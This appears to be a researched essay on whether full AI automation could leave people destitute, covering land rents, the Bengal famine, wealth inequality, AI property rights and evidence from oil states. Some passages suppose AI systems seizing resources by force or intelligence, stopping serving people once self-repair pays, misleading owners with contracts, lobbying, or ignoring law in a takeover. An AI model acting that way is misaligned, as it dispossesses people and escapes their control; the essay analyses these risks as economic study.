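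The resource that runs short might be energy rather than food. Smith points out that when motor vehicles replaced horses, calories were getting cheaper, but city land for stables and the time of the people who cared for the animals had become too valuable to use for horses. Smith thinks that if AI became valuable enough, its owners could similarly bid energy prices so high that most people could not afford fuel, electricity, manufactured goods or food. Smith considers this possible but unlikely, partly because of the limits on making chips and partly because most governments would probably step in.

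### When people would survive

The full version of Korinek's model has many goods, and people and machines can need different ones. It leads to a theorem about an economy in which machines keep getting more productive. In the long run, the marginal product of human labor and the number of people both tend to zero, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- machines gain no claim on property, so people continue to receive all the rent
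- machines have no use for the land, energy or other fixed factors that go into the goods people need
- machines depend on some good that cannot exist without human labor

The theorem describes where the economy ends up, but not when. The population could shrink over several generations without anyone starving, for example if people have fewer children because they can't afford a home to raise them in.

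Letting only people own property protects humanity as a whole, but not each person. In the worked example, landless people starve even at the human maximum, where machines own nothing. The wage also falls to 0.05 there, so the survivors live on rent, not wages. The rule might also be hard to maintain. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists several ways machines could come to command resources. Within the market, they could start with an endowment and add to it by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside it, they could exploit their superior intelligence or use force. A computer virus already uses other people's computing power without owning anything or being conscious.

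Large technology companies are a less dramatic example. According to Korinek, they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves and accumulate wealth, while their shareholders have very limited control. If AI systems ran such companies, machines could absorb much of the rent even if no law let them own property. People would still hold the shares, but the companies would spend the money on more machines.

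The condition that machines have no use for the ingredients of human goods is hard to meet on Earth, because computers need energy and space. Machines don't need vitamins or topsoil, but data centers can take up farmland. It is more plausible that machines would go mainly to deserts, oceans or space, where they would compete with people less and put pressure on farmland later.

The last condition holds only if human work is essential to something machines need, such as repairs that only a person can do. In that case, human work would become more valuable as the number of machines grew. Human customers' demand for human dancers or doctors does not meet the condition, because machines can run without dance or medical care. AGI can by definition do every job, so the condition would fail once machines reached that point, but it could hold for a long time before then.

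*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how this kind of dependence could end. AI systems in the model sometimes fail and need restoring. They can spend part of what they produce on services to people, who then help them before other systems, or on the ability to restore themselves. The strategy of serving people lasts longer when human help is effective. Once self-repair becomes productive enough, selection favors systems that stop serving people, and a mixture of the two strategies does not survive. Dependence can also weaken without any investment in self-repair. If the number of human repairers stays the same while machines multiply, each machine gets less help and so loses less by doing without it.

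### A separate human economy

Restrepo's proof about wages assumes that people whom the machine economy doesn't need could do without it. They could grow food, build houses and teach one another's children, as people did before AGI existed. The proof fails if land is scarce.

In the worked example, a million people with one unit of land can produce one unit of output without machines, just enough to live on. If they don't own the land, they have to pay 142 units in rent to grow food worth 1. Nobody will rent them a field at a price that farming can cover, even though the machines haven't made them worse at farming.

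Restrepo adds that even with scarce land, the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce factors would still rise. In the example, this total rises from 1 to about 142. Restrepo reasons that people cannot be worse off collectively, since they own these factors just as they own their labor. That is true of people as a group, but a tenant owns labor and no land, and the tenant's part of the total falls from 0.7 to 0.05.

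Farmers who own their land could stay out of the machine economy, but high land prices would still affect them through property taxes. Suppose investors expect a 5% return, so land yielding 142 units a year sells for about 2,840. A 1% property tax would then take about 28 units a year, while the land grows only 1 unit of food without machines. The owners would have to lease or sell at least part of it. That would make them rich, and most would probably be glad to do it. But their descendants would join the landless if the family sold the land and spent the money.

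A separate economy also needs tools, energy and medicine. Roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic fertilizer, which takes natural gas and large factories to make. Without access to these goods, a small group would have to live much more poorly than people do now, even on good land. It could buy them from the machine economy only if it had something to sell in return, and the goods might also stop being available. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy could become so specialized in serving AI that nobody maintains the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive.

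So the idea works for people who keep enough land, energy and equipment to support themselves. However far wages fall, they can still live on what they produce. It doesn't help a family renting a city apartment, who would have to acquire a farm before they could leave the machine economy.

### Who would buy the goods

Many people doubt that companies could prosper while most of the population is destitute, because companies need customers. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) predicts that, without redistribution or wider ownership, lost wages would weaken consumers' purchasing power until demand collapses. If so, business owners would have a selfish reason to keep people out of poverty.

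Korinek calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". Companies can sell to other companies that want electricity, chips and robots. In the worked example, machine upkeep takes 331 of the 472 units of output, or 70%, and landowners have the income to buy almost all the rest. The wages of the whole population would buy about one part in 9,000, so sellers would lose almost no sales if people without land disappeared from the market.

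Some of the demand in today's economy already comes from outside households. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, sorted US spending in the second quarter of 2018 by who or what absorbs the resources. Household consumption was 68% of the economy, investment, which Korinek counts as absorption by machines, was 18%, and government was 17%. (The total exceeds 100% because the country imports more than it exports.) Korinek thinks the machine figure is much too low, since national accounts treat most spending on AI systems as a business expense. These numbers don't show that machines already have an economy of their own, because most investment today pays for buildings and equipment that eventually serve people.

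Somebody or something still has to want the output, such as owners who want more wealth or power, or AI systems with aims of their own. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay, imagines 10,000 people who own all the automated production. They could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves, and their economy would still work. Workers matter to business owners today partly because they are also customers, but only while they have something to offer in exchange. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) describes a later stage in which autonomous AGI systems absorb a growing share of resources, so that human consumption could become too small a part of the economy to support the tax system.

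Even if business as a whole benefited from well-paid customers, no single company would have a reason to pay workers it didn't need. Suppose a carmaker keeps such a worker at $50,000 a year. The worker spends most of the money on rent, food and other companies' products, and perhaps a few hundred dollars returns to the carmaker as profit. A competitor that uses machines instead saves the whole salary and can still sell to the same worker.

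Demand could still collapse for a time. If millions of people lost their wages within a few years, supermarkets and landlords would lose income long before other industries had grown enough to make up for the loss. Owners might also neither spend nor invest their money, which would cause a recession. But a recession would not give money to people without work. Companies that sell to them would close or switch to richer customers, and the goods that poor people need could become harder to find.

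### Bengal in 1943

People have starved in places where others had enough to eat. The best-known study of this is *Poverty and Famines* (1981), in which the economist Amartya Sen examined the Bengal famine of 1943. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1.5 million to 3 million. Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

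Sen argued that people died because they could not afford enough food. Britain was fighting Japan in neighboring Burma, and military spending raised incomes in Calcutta, where the authorities also supplied subsidized food to workers in important industries. The price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, while rural laborers' wages lagged far behind. Sen used the word *entitlement* for everything a person can legally obtain with what they own, earn or receive. If a day's pay buys less rice, a laborer who owns nothing can lose the entitlement to enough food even when the harvest hasn't fallen. People could starve without anyone breaking the law, because the law protected the shops' stocks.

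Other researchers dispute the claim that food was nearly as plentiful as usual. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had relied on poor crop statistics and that the shortage was severe. In 2003 the historian Mark Tauger used harvest records from rice research stations to argue that a fungal disease had destroyed much of the crop at the end of 1942. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda also finds a real shortage, and blames the British authorities for putting the war ahead of relief. If these critics are right, Bengal is a weaker example of famine without a shortage, and importing more grain would have mattered more than Sen's account suggests.

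Sen's account resembles the worked example, in which food exists but wages are too low to buy it. The critics' account is closer to the scenario of solar panels on farmland, where less food grows and the poorest people lose out first. Smith mentions a famine that combines the two, which killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Cash crops are thought to have made it worse, as distant buyers paid for local land to grow things other than food. Markets alone did not cause any of these famines. Bengal was a colony at war, and officials there restricted trade between provinces and confiscated boats to keep them from the Japanese.

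The dispute over the harvest does not change Sen's findings about who suffered most. Farm laborers, fishermen and transport workers were among the worst affected. Barbers also lost their living, because customers struggling to buy rice stopped paying for haircuts. Peasants with their own land did much better, as did sharecroppers, who farmed other people's land for a share of the grain.

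## Whether owning capital would protect people

The peasants in Bengal who owned land did not need a wage to eat. The most common objection to the poverty argument is that whole populations can likewise live on what machines earn if machines do all the work. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the strongest version of this objection. It predicts that full automation will make most people much richer even as wages collapse, because people also receive rent, investment income, pensions and welfare payments.

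Machines would take over producing what workers used to produce, and adding more machines could multiply that output. Barnett and colleagues treat a tenfold rise in GDP as a very conservative estimate. Most families already own some assets, so in a much richer world even a small holding could pay for a comfortable retirement. A couple with $100,000 in a fund that pays 5% a year receives $5,000, which is too little to live on. If the fund grew tenfold along with the economy, the same 5% would come to $50,000.

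Public money could add to this. If US tax revenue also rose tenfold, they calculate, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay over $150,000 a year per adult. They compare the result to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month. After automation, people everywhere would be in the position of Qatari citizens, with machines doing the work that migrants do in Qatar.

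The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. This gives them an interest in the conclusion, though it doesn't make the economics wrong. They concede that people who own almost nothing before automation might "perhaps even starve". They consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies because such countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare, but that is a prediction about what governments will do. How far ownership alone would protect people depends on how many of them own enough.

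### Who owns what today

The poorer half of people own 2% of the world's wealth and the richest tenth own three-quarters, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2025). Since the 1990s, the largest fortunes have grown by about 8% a year, nearly twice as fast as the wealth of the poorer half. The average holding in that half is about $7,550, according to Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025).

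Many people own much less. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026*, which covers 56 countries and territories, counts about 1.6 billion adults with less than $10,000 in wealth. Together they hold 0.6% of the wealth in those places, or about $2,000 each. UBS also reports that the share of adults below $10,000 has fallen from almost 75% in 2000 to just over 41%. Inflation explains some of this fall, but most of these adults' parents had even less to live on if they lost their work.

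In the United States, the poorer half of households held 2.5% of net worth in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). They hold even less of the stock market, which automation would probably make more valuable. Their share is 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The Federal Reserve also estimates that they have 5.2% of the money in individual retirement plans such as 401(k)s. Social Security reaches far more people, but a tax on wages pays for most of it, so it would need another source of money if wages collapsed.

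Averages also don't show how many households have nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stocks in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel. They add that about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly homes. A cheap house would be a poor investment in an automated economy, but it could still be good insurance. The family in the apartment needed $450 a week, including $300 for rent, and earned $100. If they had owned the apartment, they would have been $50 short instead of $350, before taxes and repairs.

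These figures allow a rough test of the claim that small holdings would be enough. The poorer half of US households own $4.28 trillion by the Federal Reserve's latest count, or around $64,000 each. If that grew tenfold and paid 10% a year, the average household in that half would receive $64,000 a year. On the same assumptions, an adult who starts with $2,000 would receive $2,000 a year, or about $5.50 a day. Ownership could therefore protect a large part of a rich country's population and still leave well over a billion people unprotected, along with the Americans who have no wealth.

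The test also assumes that people can keep their assets until the growth arrives. At $450 a week, $2,000 would last about a month and $64,000 would last less than three years. If wages collapse several years before returns rise, families with small holdings will have to sell them for food and rent, and the buyers will receive the tenfold gain.

### How saving could shift ownership

Ownership can also change hands slowly, without anyone going hungry or breaking the law. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and machine-run estates own 1%. An estate could be a trust or company that AI manages, or property that an AI owns outright. All wealth earns 10% a year. People reinvest 60% of their returns and live on the rest, so their wealth grows by 6% a year. The estates have no living expenses and reinvest 95%, so their wealth grows by 9.5%.

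If the returns compound continuously, the estates draw level after

years = ln(99) / ((0.95 − 0.60) × rate of return)

| | 10% return | 30% return |
|---|---|---|
| Estates own half of all wealth | after 131 years | after 44 years |
| Human wealth by then | × 2,600 | × 2,600 |
| Estates own 99% of all wealth | after 263 years | after 88 years |

A higher return makes everyone richer sooner, but it also widens the gap between the two growth rates, so the estates catch up faster. Because human wealth grows throughout, this is *relative disempowerment*, in which people keep or increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. People whose wealth has grown 2,600-fold are not poor if the things they need cost about the same as before.

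People could become poor if the price of a necessity rose in step with the economy's total wealth. Suppose land earns 10% of all income and growing everyone's food takes a tenth of the land. The rent on that land is then 1% of all income, however large the economy gets. People as a group spend 40% of their returns, so they can pay this rent until their share of wealth falls to 2.5%. At a 10% return, that takes about 236 years.

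The poorer half would reach the limit much sooner. If they own 2% of human wealth, as they do now, need half of the food, and have no wages or help, they can no longer afford that food once the human share of wealth falls to about 62%. That takes 117 years at a 10% return and 39 years at 30%. By then their spending has grown about 1,100-fold, but the rent on the land that feeds them has grown about 1,700-fold. They could postpone the shortage by spending all their returns, but their wealth would then stop growing. If land earned only 5% of income, the shortage would begin after 154 years instead of 117.

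In this example, people go hungry even though humans together still own most of the world's wealth. For the poorest, how wealth is divided among people matters more than how much machines own. The kind of wealth people have also matters, since a family that owned its own field would not have to pay the rising rent.

The example probably exaggerates how much rich people would spend. Someone whose wealth had grown 2,600-fold could live in luxury on far less than 40% of the returns and reinvest the rest, as an estate would. Human owners as a group might then keep pace with the machines, but those who did would be the richest and most patient. Their saving would help humanity's share but do little for other people.

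### Inequality among people

Trammell and Patel expect differences in saving to increase inequality among people as well. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this claim is wrong about the past. When the rich built up capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, because extra capital was of little use without more workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Machines that can do all the work would remove the need for workers, so this correction would stop.

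The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to 0.75. But stocks would gain more than houses, and they are owned much more unequally, with a coefficient above 0.9. Even if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at around 0.95. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

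High inequality does not by itself make anyone destitute, and Trammell and Patel allow that wages could be very high in absolute terms. But they also point out that a person who loses everything today can get a job and start again. If wages were negligible, they argue, a family that spent or lost its capital could never earn it back, and its descendants would inherit nothing.

Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years. They had many workers with few machines, so importing equipment and know-how raised output quickly. If machines no longer needed workers, investors would lose this reason to build there, and each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Many of the adults with less than $10,000 live in countries that have been catching up this way. Oil or minerals could help some of these countries, but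 foreigners often own them, including about half of those in South Africa.

In the essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, the blogger Rudolf L predicts that inequality would freeze instead of growing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes the argument. AI would take over all work, including starting companies, so nobody could move up in wealth by founding one. Everyone would also have about equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at about the same rate. Trammell and Patel doubt that returns would be so equal, because some investments are open only to people with a lot of money. The disagreement matters to a millionaire who hopes to keep up with billionaires, but not to somebody with nothing to invest, who would earn nothing at any rate of return.

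The economist Brian Albrecht replied to Trammell and Patel in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), arguing that workers are unlikely to lose their whole share of income. That would happen only if machines replaced people perfectly, or if capital kept growing forever without its return falling too low to attract savers. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because next year's chips reduce the value of this year's, and investors want compensation for the loss. Capital's share of income might therefore stop rising at 60% or 70%, and people who own no capital would still earn wages.

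Whether those wages would be enough depends on what stops capital from growing. Albrecht mentions a shortage of land as one possibility. In Korinek's land example, a land shortage stops machines from multiplying, and the wage ends at 5% of the subsistence level. A limit on capital helps workers if machines still need them, but not if workers and machines compete for the same scarce land.

*Dos Capital*, another reply, objects to the emphasis on inequality. It argues that a person with a thousand times today's wealth has little reason to mind if somebody else owns a galaxy. But people without capital would starve unless somebody gave them something, even though prices would fall and quality would improve. A very small tax would cover the cost in a world that rich, if a government could still collect it.

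### Why today's owners might miss the growth

Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), doubts that people who own capital today will go on owning a large part of it, as they do in all these accounts. The landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the state. Within 100 to 200 years it had become minor or irrelevant, in many countries without violence. The best returns came from factories, canals and railways instead of farmland. Many industrialists started with a small loan for one mill or mine and expanded with the profits, so they needed little money from landowners.

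An investor today can try to avoid the aristocrats' mistake by buying an index fund, which holds a small part of many companies. Millidge replies that such funds hold established companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new ones. US data partly support this. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Index funds still capture some of private companies' growth, because listed companies own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

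Human owners could also lose their share of wealth gradually. An investor never knows exactly how much an AI-run business will earn, and so can't bargain for all of the gain. If independent AIs keep some of it, they can invest it and compete with the original owners. If people start with all wealth and lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they own about half after 69 rounds, but if they lose 10% each round, they own less than half after seven. Fast growth shortens the rounds, so people would lose their share sooner.

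Shareholders may also have little control over what they own. Managers know more about a company than its investors do and care more about its decisions. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AIs that think faster than any shareholder and work in industries that people barely understand. People could lose practical control of the economy while still legally owning most of it.

The comparison with the aristocracy is better evidence about losing power than about going hungry. Few aristocrats starved, and some families became enormously rich because of where their land was. The Grosvenors, for example, still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. Other British landowners lost income from the 1870s on because ships and railways brought in cheap American grain, which lowered rents on English farms. Machines that compete for land and energy would raise rents, so landowners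 might do better this time and their tenants might do worse.

Millidge does not predict poverty either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* says that people will probably live much better than now during a transition that could last decades or centuries, and that those who invest well will earn high returns. People's long-run survival depends on how much AIs want the same resources as people, and on whether AIs find it easier to expand elsewhere than to price people out of energy.

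### Whether property would stay secure

A share certificate or a title deed is worth something only if others respect it. People who could neither work productively nor fight would depend on machines, or on whoever controls those machines, to leave their property alone.

Barnett thinks capable AIs would have their own reasons to respect human property. Contracts and courts would let them trade with one another and settle disputes without fighting. An AI that helped to seize people's property would weaken the rules that protected its own. Barnett compares people in such a world to retirees, who no longer work but live comfortably on savings and pensions. Younger people could easily overpower retirees, but the same laws protect both groups.

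The comparison with retirees leaves out some of what protects them. They vote, they have children and grandchildren, and most workers expect to retire one day and want the same protection. An AI does not expect to become human, so its reason to respect human property would have to come from its training, from the law, or from fear that its own property would be taken next.

AIs might also protect one another's property but not people's. *Dos Capital* considers this likely if people stayed rich long after losing their power, because stronger groups have often taken the property of rich but weak ones. It quotes several writers who doubt that ownership would survive at all. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a legal claim against a superintelligent AI to waving an index card at the sea. If AIs ignored the law, however, that would be a takeover, which the argument about poverty does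 not depend on.

Owners with little power can lose their property even when the law stays in force. The Dawes Act of 1887 began to divide Native American reservations into individually owned plots. The US government sold much of the remaining land to settlers, and many of the new owners lost their plots through sales, unpaid property taxes or fraud. Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. Congress, the courts and ordinary buyers carried out most of this transfer openly, though some of the losses involved crimes.

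More capable AIs could find many lawful ways to acquire what people own. They could write contracts whose consequences few people would foresee, advertise persuasively, or lobby for higher taxes on land that produces little. An AI aligned with an owner could defend them by reading the contract and advising against the sale. This protection would be weakest for people with only a house or a small plot to lose, who might be unable to afford an adviser as capable as the other side's.

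Property is therefore likely to be safest while its owners still have votes, allies or something else that others need. It may be least safe after full automation, when most people would have no other income. Capable AIs that trade with each other have a reason to keep the law among themselves, but much less reason to protect people who have little to trade.

### If AIs could own property

At present, an AI cannot own a house or a bank account. Everything it earns belongs to a person, a company or a government. However unequally the money is distributed, some person has a legal claim to it, and a government knows whom to tax.

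Some writers want to let AIs own property. *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving AIs many of the legal rights of adult humans, including the rights to own themselves and make contracts. Supporters argue that an AI with savings to lose would have a reason to obey the law and honor its contracts, and that a person it harmed could sue it for damages. The A-corps proposed in *How to Count AIs* would also let AI systems hold property.

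Letting AIs own property would also let them keep returns out of human ownership permanently. If an AI saves 95% of what it earns for a human owner, that owner gets richer and can later spend the money or give it away, but an AI that owns the savings can keep reinvesting them forever. *Dos Capital* concludes that AIs would then end up with all the capital, even if everyone respected human property, but it also notes that banning AI ownership would make it very difficult for AIs to do business. The choice matters most for law-abiding independent AI, since an owner-aligned AI would pass its earnings on to its owner.

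A ban would help a family with no property only if the human owners were more willing to share than the AIs, or easier for a government to tax.

A ban might change less than it seems, because wealth can already grow without any living person being free to spend it. Trammell and Patel note that rich people can set up trusts that support their descendants but prevent them from spending the money quickly. US law requires many charitable foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. If investments earned 100% a year, a foundation paying out only this minimum would reinvest 95% of its returns, like the estates in the saving example. An AI could manage such a foundation for centuries without owning anything.

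## Whether governments would support people they no longer need

People who cannot live on wages or property need someone else to pay for their food and housing. A common objection to the poverty argument is that supporting them would cost very little once machines do all the work, so a government or a few rich people would surely pay.

### What support would cost

Giving $10 a day to each of the world's 8 billion people would cost about $29 trillion a year. World output in 2026 is about $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), so this support would take 23% of it. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, the share is 13%.

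The table shows how the 23% would change as the economy grew. The last two columns show the results if the prices of some or all necessities rose in step with output, as they might if machines bid up the rent on land.

| World output | Prices of necessities stay the same | Half of the cost rises with output | All of the cost rises with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 10 times as large | 2.3% | 12.7% | 23% |
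| 100 times as large | 0.23% | 11.7% | 23% |

If prices stay stable, support soon becomes a trivial expense. If half of the $10 pays for things whose prices rise as fast as output, the share spent on support never falls below about 11.6%. If all of it pays for such things, growth doesn't reduce that share.

Even 23% is within reach, since the governments of rich countries already spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and benefits. But $10 a day each would give the family of four in the apartment only $280 a week, and with its $100 in wages it would still be $70 short.

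The growth also has to arrive in time. At the 3.1% a year that the IMF expects for 2026, output would take about 75 years to grow tenfold, and at 30% a year it would take about nine. If wages collapsed early in such a boom, supporting people would be expensive for several years before it became cheap.

Two participants in an online forum debate disagreed about whether the cost of supporting people would be negligible. One argued that feeding everybody takes around 1% of world output today and would take a smaller share in a richer economy, so people whose AIs obeyed them could keep everyone else alive and barely fall behind their rivals. The other replied that AI could do far more valuable work with the land and energy that a person needs. The second participant accepted that the cost would eventually become negligible, but expected people to remain expensive to support during a transition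 period.

The critic also called enough food a low standard, because keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would cost as much as all of today's output. One percent of output is about 43 cents per person per day, which might buy enough grain but would not pay for housing or medical care. The first participant was claiming only that survival is cheap, and did not think this should reassure the typical person.

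The critic also argued that a country that supports its people might lose out to one that spends everything on growth and weapons, just as a company that keeps workers it doesn't need would lose out to one that uses machines.

How much a country would lose by supporting its people depends on the price of necessities. Suppose two countries, each with ten times today's average output per person, reinvest 60% of their output and grow by 30% a year. One of them then cuts this investment to support its people at a living standard of $10 a day. If prices stay the same, its economy ends up only about 4% smaller than its rival's, a gap its government could ignore. If prices rise so much that support always takes 23% of output, the rival's economy is more than six times as large after 20 years, which could decide a war.

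Military competition can strain social budgets even without AI. The IMF warns in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) that higher defense spending risks crowding out social spending, which could cause unrest.

### Why states came to look after people

A government that can afford to support people still needs a reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. They cite Charles Tilly, a scholar of how states develop, who argued in 1990 that this dependence made governments more responsive. Governments needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. They had reason to build schools because industrial economies required workers who could read, and to extend political rights because armies drawn from the whole population required soldiers willing to fight.

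Dictators also depend on people, because their police and soldiers can refuse an order to shoot. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI could remove each kind of dependence. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages, automated forces would replace soldiers and police officers, and surveillance could let a government stop protests while they were still small.

Luke Drago, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that when governments and companies earn their money from AI instead of from people's work, they lose their incentive to invest in people. He calls this the *intelligence curse*. For example, a government can recover the cost of a school through the taxes its students later pay, but not if those students never earn a wage. Drago expects that, without intervention, most people would struggle to meet their basic needs or would rely on charity.

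Most rich countries are still far from this situation. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and 6.5% in the United States. Most of the rest came from people's wages and spending. A rising share from companies would be an early sign that governments were starting to depend less on workers.

A reader of Drago's essay objected that AI differs from oil. An oil field keeps most of its value whatever other producers do, but an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors, so nobody could just collect the income. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't help people without work, because money that companies must spend on the next AI system isn't available to support them.

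### Evidence from oil states

Oil-dependent countries are the closest available test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens. Political scientists call them *rentier states*. The *resource curse* is the claim that such natural wealth damages a country's politics or economy.

The political scientist Michael Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the hundreds of studies published since 2001. He found strong evidence that oil and gas make authoritarian governments last longer, increase some kinds of corruption and help trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. Other minerals have no consistent link with dictatorship, though some are associated with civil war.

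Between 1960 and 1979, authoritarian countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it. Ross also cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy.

Countries with oil differ from others in many ways, so researchers have also looked for evidence within countries. In Brazil, the federal government sends money to towns according to population, which let researchers compare towns just above and just below a cutoff. A 10% rise in this money went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that random audits uncovered. Like oil income, the money reached mayors without their having to tax local people.

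An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia tested more directly whether taxation makes people hold their government to account. Villagers watched public officials more closely after the researchers had them experience paying a tax, but not after they experienced receiving a windfall. People living on public payments from AI profits might likewise pay less attention to how officials spent the rest. But if they needed those payments to eat, they would have a stronger reason to watch than the villagers did.

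Some researchers doubt that the resource curse exists. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that lasting differences between countries could explain both their reliance on resources and their form of government. They therefore followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals had made countries less democratic.

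In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Oil had little effect on democracy before the 1970s, when a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year.

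If this explanation is right, a government that received AI profits directly would be at more risk than one that had to tax many private companies. Ross also cites a study of five oil-rich former Soviet republics that fits this explanation. It found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry.

Doubts remain even about the years since 1980. Short-term rises in oil income have no consistent effect on democracy, and one study using 19 measures of government quality found little evidence of harm. Poliscidata's *Correcting the Resource Curse* uses the history of the Arabian Peninsula to describe a further problem, survivorship bias. If small monarchies with oil stayed independent while larger states absorbed those without it, researchers today will find many oil monarchies and few similar countries without oil to compare them with.

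Evidence that natural resources damage the economy is weaker. According to the encyclopedia article *Resource curse*, a 2016 review found that about 40% of studies reported a negative effect on long-term growth, 40% no effect and 20% a positive one.

Most of this research measures democracy, corruption or growth, and a country can do badly on all three without letting its people go hungry. The research is therefore better evidence that people would lose influence over a government that didn't need them than that the government would abandon them.

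### Why some oil states are generous

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while a small circle around the president kept the money.

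Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that rulers of oil states spend money on ordinary people when they fear being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced a left-wing rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and used public services to win people over. Eibl and Hertog then compared how welfare changed in countries around the world after such threats appeared with how it changed in countries that had not faced them. Threats to the central government led to better welfare in oil-rich countries, but not in others.

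Governments that try to buy peace can also fail by paying too little. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) find that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict but handing over a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent conflict best.

Oman shows that governments with their own income don't always neglect people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) exaggerate when they write in *Position*, a paper about taxing AI, that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But if Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis received schools and hospitals because they could threaten the government. A ruler whose machines could put down any rebellion would not have that reason to provide them.

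Other Gulf monarchies support their citizens partly by employing them. In 2001, most of these states employed over 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026). This shows that a state can give a comfortable living to people whose work it could largely do without. It can also take some of that living back, as Saudi Arabia did in 2020 when oil revenue fell and it tripled its sales tax to 15%.

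The Democratic Republic of the Congo, often cited as a warning in this debate, shows that a country's wealth may never reach its people. It has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground, and wars and weak government have kept the state from collecting much of their value. Congo therefore provides little evidence of how a rich and capable government would treat its people, and Equatorial Guinea is a closer comparison.

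The optimists' favorite example is Norway, which was already a prosperous democracy when companies found oil there in 1969 and remained one. Its government saved much of the oil income in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per resident. One participant in a forum discussion argued that Norway would stay democratic even if resource income rose to 95% of its economy, and that its poorest tenth would then live better than the richest tenth in any major Western country today. In this view, every rich democracy that later became rich in resources has stayed democratic.

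The same participant admitted that this was a sample of one. Adding Britain and the Netherlands, which were also rich democracies when they found oil or gas, would add little information. Oil and gas bring in around a fifth of Norway's national income and a much smaller share of Britain's and the Netherlands'. All three governments still need their citizens to work and pay taxes, so these cases don't show what happens when that need disappears. Norway does show that a democracy can decide to share a windfall while its voters still have power.

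### Voters, welfare states and donors

In a democracy, people who lost their income could still vote. If they were the majority, they could elect a government that taxed the owners of AI and paid everyone else enough to live on. Voting is probably the best protection for citizens of rich democracies, because it doesn't require the owners to be generous.

The protection lasts only while winning an election gives people control of the state. A leader who wants to ignore an election result today needs thousands of officials, judges and soldiers to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs, the leader would only need the systems to obey. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a less dramatic possibility, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

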